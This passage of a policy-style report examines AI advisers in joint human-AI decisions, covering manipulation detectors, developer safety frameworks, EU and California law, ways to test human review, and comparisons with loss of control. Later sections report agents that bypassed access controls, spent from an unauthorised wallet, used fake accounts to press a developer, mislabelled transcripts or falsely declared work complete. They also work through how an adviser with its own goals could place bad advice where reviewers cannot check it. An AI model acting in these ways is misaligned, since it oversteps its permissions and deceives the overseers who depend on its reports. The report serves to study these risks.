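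False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use. In the group with dismissable warnings, the Watchdog detector missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised about 4.1 alarms on the other 18 replies. Human checkers found manipulation in about 2% of such replies, so most of those alarms were probably false. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about nine correct alarms and 224 false ones in 1,000 replies, and people tend to ignore warnings that appear too often.

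Tests on people, such as those that Google DeepMind (2026) runs, measure the effect directly, but they need large samples, which makes them expensive. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, a developer needs about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models:

people per group ≈ 16 × (30 ÷ 3)² = 1,600

Adjusting for people's initial opinions reduces that number. But a test before release can't cover a system prompt that a customer writes afterwards, so purchasers would have to test for bias again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

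### How developers' safety frameworks treat manipulation

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The company would then have to add safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval before releasing the model externally.

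The framework calls the threshold exploratory. It also lets the company consider whether rivals already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, since one more release might then add little risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. For joint human-AI decisions, the main gap is that the threshold covers only misuse. An assistant that has learned to flatter its users, or one that experts follow too readily, could do widespread harm without anyone misusing it.

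In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

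The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a category for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. OpenAI's criteria suit the risks of weapons better than those of advice, because most harm from bad advice builds up slowly over many decisions and could be large in total without any one case being severe or immediate.

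OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons such as biological ones. It sets capability tiers for the other three (for weapons, the tiers cover biological and chemical threats) but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. Monitoring has exposed many influence operations, but it is less likely to reveal a bias in OpenAI's own model, because no user's account would look suspicious.

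Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The company's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons, neither of which concerns persuasion. They are a security incident and a forthcoming model with potentially critical hacking abilities.

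### What an institution can do itself

A ministry can ask two models from different companies to analyse the same data, though this won't expose mistakes that both models make. The second model should work from the original data without seeing the first one's draft, because the draft could anchor it or leave out a relevant study. If the two analyses disagree, officials know which choices to examine.

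A second human reviewer may add less than managers expect. In the earlier example, an adviser was right 80% of the time, and a careful official kept 95% of its right answers and overturned 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose that a second person with the same habits reviews each case independently, and that either of them can overturn the adviser. They would keep 90.25% of the right answers and overturn 51% of the wrong ones:

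0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 82.4%

One reviewer achieved 82%, and adding a second raises that by less than half a percentage point. The second reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more good advice. If she knows that a colleague has already approved the case, she may look less closely and catch fewer errors. She could contribute more in a different role, such as choosing the outcome and method before anyone sees a result.

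An audit trail records which model and prompt produced a recommendation, which sources it used, what the official thought beforehand and what she changed. It lets investigators reconstruct a bad decision, though it doesn't prevent one. It could also reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as an office that never overturns a recommendation or approves forty-page briefings in two minutes. Officials who know managers watch these figures may make token changes, so somebody still has to read a sample of the files.

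### What the law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

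The savings experiment shows how hard this could be to prove. The chatbot clearly led some people to the worse fund, but about a third chose it without any advice, so no individual customer could easily show that the chatbot was responsible. Each might also have lost only about 5% of a small sum. But Article 5 counts harm to groups, so a regulator might add up many small losses.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence on high-stakes decision-makers as well as on large populations. The only examples in OpenAI's framework,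 which was written partly to meet the code, are public campaigns such as election interference. A developer that tested only for such campaigns could miss a model that misleads a minister it advises.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework describes these as risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If an AI adviser cost a million savers $500 each, the harm would not meet this definition, because the losses would total $500 million and be spread over a million separate conversations. OpenAI has supported bills in California and Florida on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Such labels can expose a fake video, but they don't help an official who already knows that an AI wrote her briefing.

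Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many of the systems used to screen job applicants, decide who receives public benefits or assist judges. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

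These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 will probably not cover a chatbot that helps the official evaluate a whole training programme, though it could cover one that decides which applicants get a place. The Act does not apply to military systems such as Maven.

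### A human decision and a working review

A rule that a human must decide is easy to check, because the file is either signed or not. But a commander who approves a strike after a glance at the file complies with it, as does an official who accepts every recommendation. Requiring human review to be effective would require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring effective oversight, but it sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. It also calls for people to remain aware of automation bias, but in the experiments on steering, people who knew about the influence often followed it anyway.

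An institution can measure whether its review works by planting known mistakes in the files its officials review. If an official catches six out of 20, her estimated detection rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. With 200 planted mistakes across several ministries, the same rate would have a narrower range of about 24–37%. The test also needs sound recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. Someone has to remove the planted mistakes before they affect a real decision.

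Planted mistakes cannot test how officials handle judgement calls, where neither option is wrong. For these, an institution could copy the Greenfields design and randomly vary which option the adviser favours in practice cases. If the officials' choices change with the option the adviser favours, their signatures don't show that they decided independently. A regulator could require both tests without deciding the right outcome in any particular case.

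## How these risks compare with loss of control

When officials sign whatever their AI adviser recommends, their institution has lost some control over its decisions, even though no AI tried to take it. Many researchers worry about a much larger loss, in which people can no longer control AI at all. The two problems overlap, but they differ in how good the evidence is, how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely recovery is.

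### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, the AI undermines human control, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. The report concentrates on the active kind and discusses the passive kind mostly in a footnote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both in a single definition.

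Active loss of control requires an AI that can undermine control and tends to do so, and people who deploy it where it has the opportunity. Passive loss requires only that people keep handing over decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could bring this about through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", because a company or army that refuses to rely on AI falls behind those that rely on it. For example, a ministry might save time by letting an AI adviser pick the method for one evaluation, then the indicators for the next, then the list of programmes worth evaluating, without any of these steps looking like giving up control.

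An official who defers to her AI adviser on one training programme hasn't lost control in either sense, because she can still get a second analysis or switch the adviser off. Her ministry comes closer to passive loss of control if nobody on the staff can do the work any more, the auditors use the same model and deadlines are based on how fast an AI works. Bad joint decisions can therefore contribute to passive loss of control, but a saver who ends up in the worse fund is harmed even if no loss of control follows.

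| | Bad joint decisions | Passive loss of control | Active loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence so far | Experiments on thousands of people, mostly with low stakes; a few disputed real cases | Signs of heavy reliance and weaker learning; no measure for a whole society | Simulations and incidents during testing; no known case in which people could not regain control |
| Timing | Already happening | Gradual, with no clear starting point | Needs more capable AI; experts disagree about when, or whether, it will happen |
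| Worst outcome | Deaths, repression or war | People can no longer steer their economies or governments | Human extinction |
| Reversibility | Institutions can usually change course, though victims may not recover | Harder as skills and alternatives disappear | Extremely costly or impossible |
| Who is responsible | Particular officials, suppliers or operators | Many institutions, none of which chose the outcome | Mainly developers and whoever gave the AI access |
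| What reduces it | Independent judgement, tests for bias, reviews that catch mistakes | Keeping skills, rival suppliers and the ability to refuse | Better training, monitoring, limits on what the AI can reach |

The evidence for active loss of control is weaker than the public argument suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. Three raters assessed whether each study measured what it intended to, covered the whole property and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its findings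 would hold outside the laboratory.

The same review explains why this comparison is partly unfair. Its studies covered models only up to mid-2025. A realistic test of whether an AI can escape its developer's control could also be dangerous, so the best possible evidence for the worst abilities may never exist. Researchers can safely ask 233 people to choose a fitness tracker with a manipulative chatbot, so the risks of joint decisions will always look better documented than loss of control. Passive loss of control, like active loss, is hard to test, because researchers cannot randomly assign some countries to depend on AI for 20 years.

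"Reversible" can also mean either that a harm can be undone or that the practice behind it can be corrected. Nobody can undo the deaths at the Minab school, but the armed forces can change how they check targets. In an irreversible loss of control, people would also lose the ability to make that kind of correction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plans on the difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain, and a response could achieve something only in the first case.

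### Which risk should come first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most effort into the left-hand column of the table. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change their habits slowly. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's aims conflict with those of its makers, as speculative. They recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to notice and recover from many kinds of failure. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, as some people propose in order to keep it under control, would concentrate power.

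Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI, so their optimism depends on that supervision working. If supervisors mostly approve what they see, people could remain formally in charge of a system that nobody is checking. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the savings-plan experiment, the chatbot steered more people to the worse fund than human advisers did, which is some evidence against this prediction, though the sums were small.

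Those who put loss of control first usually appeal to its permanence. Suppose bad joint decisions cost one unit of harm a year, and institutions need 30 years to fix the problem, for a total of 30. Suppose a permanent loss of control costs 100 units a year, and we count the next 1,000 years. If its probability is p, then

expected harm = 100 × 1,000 × p

This exceeds 30 once p is above 0.03%, or above 0.6% if we count only the next 50 years. The argument can therefore hold even if loss of control is unlikely, but it depends on how much the distant future matters and on whether the loss would be permanent.

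Narayanan and Kapoor have replied to such arguments that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. The objection is serious, because nobody has a method that can distinguish 0.03% from 0.003%. It applies equally to anyone confident that the probability is negligible.

By September 2026, some people in the industry saw the permanence argument as more urgent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that a wave of misbehaviour by AI agents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress had led researchers and company leaders to call for development to slow soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Cotra still describes the science of loss of control as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to take control.

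### Harms that accumulate

Some writers think present harms could lead to eventual catastrophe, so they reject the choice between the two. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe abruptly, from accumulative ones. In the second kind, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust, weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. For example, a country whose officials can't agree on basic facts might mishandle a pandemic or a border clash that had nothing to do with AI.

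This changes the calculation above, because bad joint decisions would also raise p. However, the argument depends on the harms building on each other faster than societies repair them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate and cross a threshold, but calls this highly speculative and notes that nobody has a method for detecting it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more specific mechanism. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI follows its instructions. Changes in one area could speed up changes in another, for example if companies that no longer need many workers pay for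 lobbying that weakens labour law. Without anyone planning it, institutions would also lose people who can refuse an order, and that loss would help somebody seize power.

One counterargument is that voters would object long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues think these objections may fail, because the pressures that make companies and states adopt AI would also weaken people's political influence. There is little evidence for either view yet. Governments still depend heavily on human labour, and the experiments on deference don't test whether an institution cares less about its citizens once it needs them less.

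*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people can still do rather than what AI can do. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to choose and revise their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The different parts of the system must work towards compatible goals.

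By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. The labour ministry's sensing fails if a summary omits the only good follow-up study. Its goal-setting fails if the adviser's outline determines which question the ministry asks. Someone can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, as when an official no longer chooses the statistical method but still decides whether to fund the programme. The Greenfields analysts had lost some control over the method without realising it, and the board above them had lost more, because it didn't know there had been a choice.

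The definition makes it easy to say what went wrong in such cases and gives an institution something to check, but it also covers very ordinary failures. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, so finding more of it does not mean that a catastrophe is nearer. Anyone claiming that the loss is severe or permanent still has to argue for that separately.

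### What experts and the public think

Surveys of experts show wide disagreement and don't clearly rank one concern above the other. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, even though this narrower event can't be more probable. The answers evidently depend on wording, so the calculation above shouldn't treat them as measurements.

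The same researchers also worried about nearer-term risks. In the survey, 86% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easy to spread false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The survey is three years old, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on politics or institutions.

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic risks from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. Their three experiments, on 10,800 people, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but immediate harms worried them more throughout.

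The experiments measured what individuals worried about after reading headlines. Worrying about two risks is easier than hiring regulatory staff for both, so talk of extinction could still draw money and laws away from other problems. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit criteria meant for severe harms, which illustrates how a focus on catastrophe could do the same inside a company. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. They add that tests of persuasion are useful against both loss of control and misuse, so some spending doesn't require choosing between them.

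### Persuasive AI without an agent

Before chatbots were widely used, two essays considered whether persuasive AI could do lasting damage without any AI acting as an agent. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses systems that could take any conclusion and target audience from a user and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Taking an argument at face value would then be risky, like opening an unknown email attachment. People might stop listening to arguments and judge only whether the speaker seemed to be on their side.

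Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and did not expect the world to go mad. He thought persuasion tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too, so people's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. His attention has since moved to AI that acts as an agent, though this does not mean he has withdrawn the earlier argument. He was a lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems with aims of their own escape human control. Cotra links to him among those who want development to slow down.

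Beth Barnes developed the idea in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. Human persuasion is limited by how much time people can spend on each other, and friends and partners probably influence us much more than strangers do. AI companions or assistants could give everyone that time. Groups that try hardest to spread their beliefs could then keep their members and pass on their beliefs more faithfully. In the worst case, this could produce stable authoritarian states, or communities so closed to one another that they can no longer reason together or co-operate.

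The essay's "assistant bot" is close to the AI adviser in a joint decision. Users come to trust it because it is right on matters they can check, and then rely on it for matters they can't. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a system would be possible at least a year before AI that could plan strategically over long periods, but called these estimates "very made-up". Barnes also predicted that training on simple customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, which is roughly what OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

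Other parts of Barnes's argument now look weaker. It depends on a period when AI is highly persuasive but can't yet plan, but in 2026 persuasive chatbots and agents that carry out long tasks are arriving together. The field experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant found little effect on political views over eight weeks, although Barnes was thinking of relationships that last for months or years.

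Barnes estimated that persuasion, as a distinct threat, was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from misaligned AI. A later note at the top says the essay focuses too much on whether dangerous persuasion would come before AI with strategic aims. According to the note, the bigger danger may be that developers make AI do what its users want while people are still too poor at reasoning about their own values to use persuasive systems safely. One example would be an obedient AI that gives an official excellent arguments for whatever she already believes.

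### How an AI with its own goals could use deference

If an AI did have goals of its own, it could easily pursue them through people's habit of following its advice. It would not need to break into anything if the person with the authority to approve its plans usually approved them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among the abilities that could enable loss of control, alongside deception and evading oversight.

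Human review also works much worse against an adversary than against an adviser that makes honest mistakes. Suppose an official catches 55% of the errors in figures she can look up, but only 5% of the errors in estimates she can't check. If an adviser's mistakes fall equally into both groups, she catches 30% of them. An adviser with its own goals could put all its bad advice into the second group. The chance that she catches at least one of ten pieces of bad advice is then

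honest mistakes: 1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 97%

advice placed where she can't check it: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a ministry planted random mistakes in her files, it would measure the 30% and conclude that she would soon notice a pattern. To learn how she would do against an adversary, it would also have to plant mistakes chosen to get past her. The adviser would need to know where she is weak, but after a year of working with her, it would have seen which of its errors she corrected.

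*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an AI seeking power could work through people. Human leaders have taken over countries by recruiting followers, so an AI could choose several promising people and support whichever of them made progress. Commenters reasonably objected that people have evolved to resist manipulation, so persuasion may be harder for AI to master than mathematics, and that cult leaders use much more than words. Another commenter asked what the AI would do next if it still needed people to run everything, and how the result would differ from rule by a human with the same aims. An AI needs much less than this to influence a decision it makes jointly with an official, because the official has already asked for its advice.

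Some safeguards, such as a limit on which systems an agent can reach, work without an alert reviewer and however persuasive the agent is. But people decide whether to keep that limit, and they may ask an AI whether the limit is slowing their work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. If developers rely on AI to sort the evidence about other AI, a few wrong labels could affect a safety decision without the AI having to persuade anyone.

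### Whether AI still lacks goals of its own

Kokotajlo and Barnes wrote about a period before machines had goals. In late 2026, AI systems sometimes act against the wishes of the people who run them, so it is less clear that the world is still in that period.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. One agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable, but the agent went ahead anyway. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

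In both cases, somebody had given the agent its task and the agent used forbidden means to complete it, which is different from having goals of its own. Bengio suggests that training may be the cause, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it. Sycophancy can arise in much the same way, when people reward an answer because they missed its flaws.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is more directly relevant to joint decisions. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*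 (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone, but it treated the developer's approval as an obstacle to completing its task.

The figure of nine in 43 comes from a hacking exercise in which the model worked without its normal restrictions, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Severe cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude gained access to outside systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which makes its behaviour easier to excuse. The company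 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. However, an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents, and Claude itself did the second stage of the larger search.

People also disagree about what such incidents show. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Both interpretations could be partly right, because the misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems but not everything it did there.

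METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also looked for more deliberate misbehaviour by agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised operations in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. But the models were so bad at key steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage.

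Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

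The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The review's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve, unless the evidence about their goals improves as well.

"Before machines have goals" therefore still describes most joint decisions in late 2026. Nothing suggests that the official's chatbot has plans for her training programme. But the phrase no longer safely describes the most capable agents, which sometimes deceive people or evade controls to finish a task. A supervisor often can't tell from the outside whether an agent has goals. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts for agents that declared unfinished work complete or concealed errors. Such a report misleads its reader equally whether the agent had a reason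 for it or had merely learned that confident reports earn approval.

Humans and AI are also beginning to decide together whether AI is safe. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. A model could bias that review by giving readers the conclusions they hoped for, even if it had no goals of its own, and it would have a reason to bias the review if it did have such goals.
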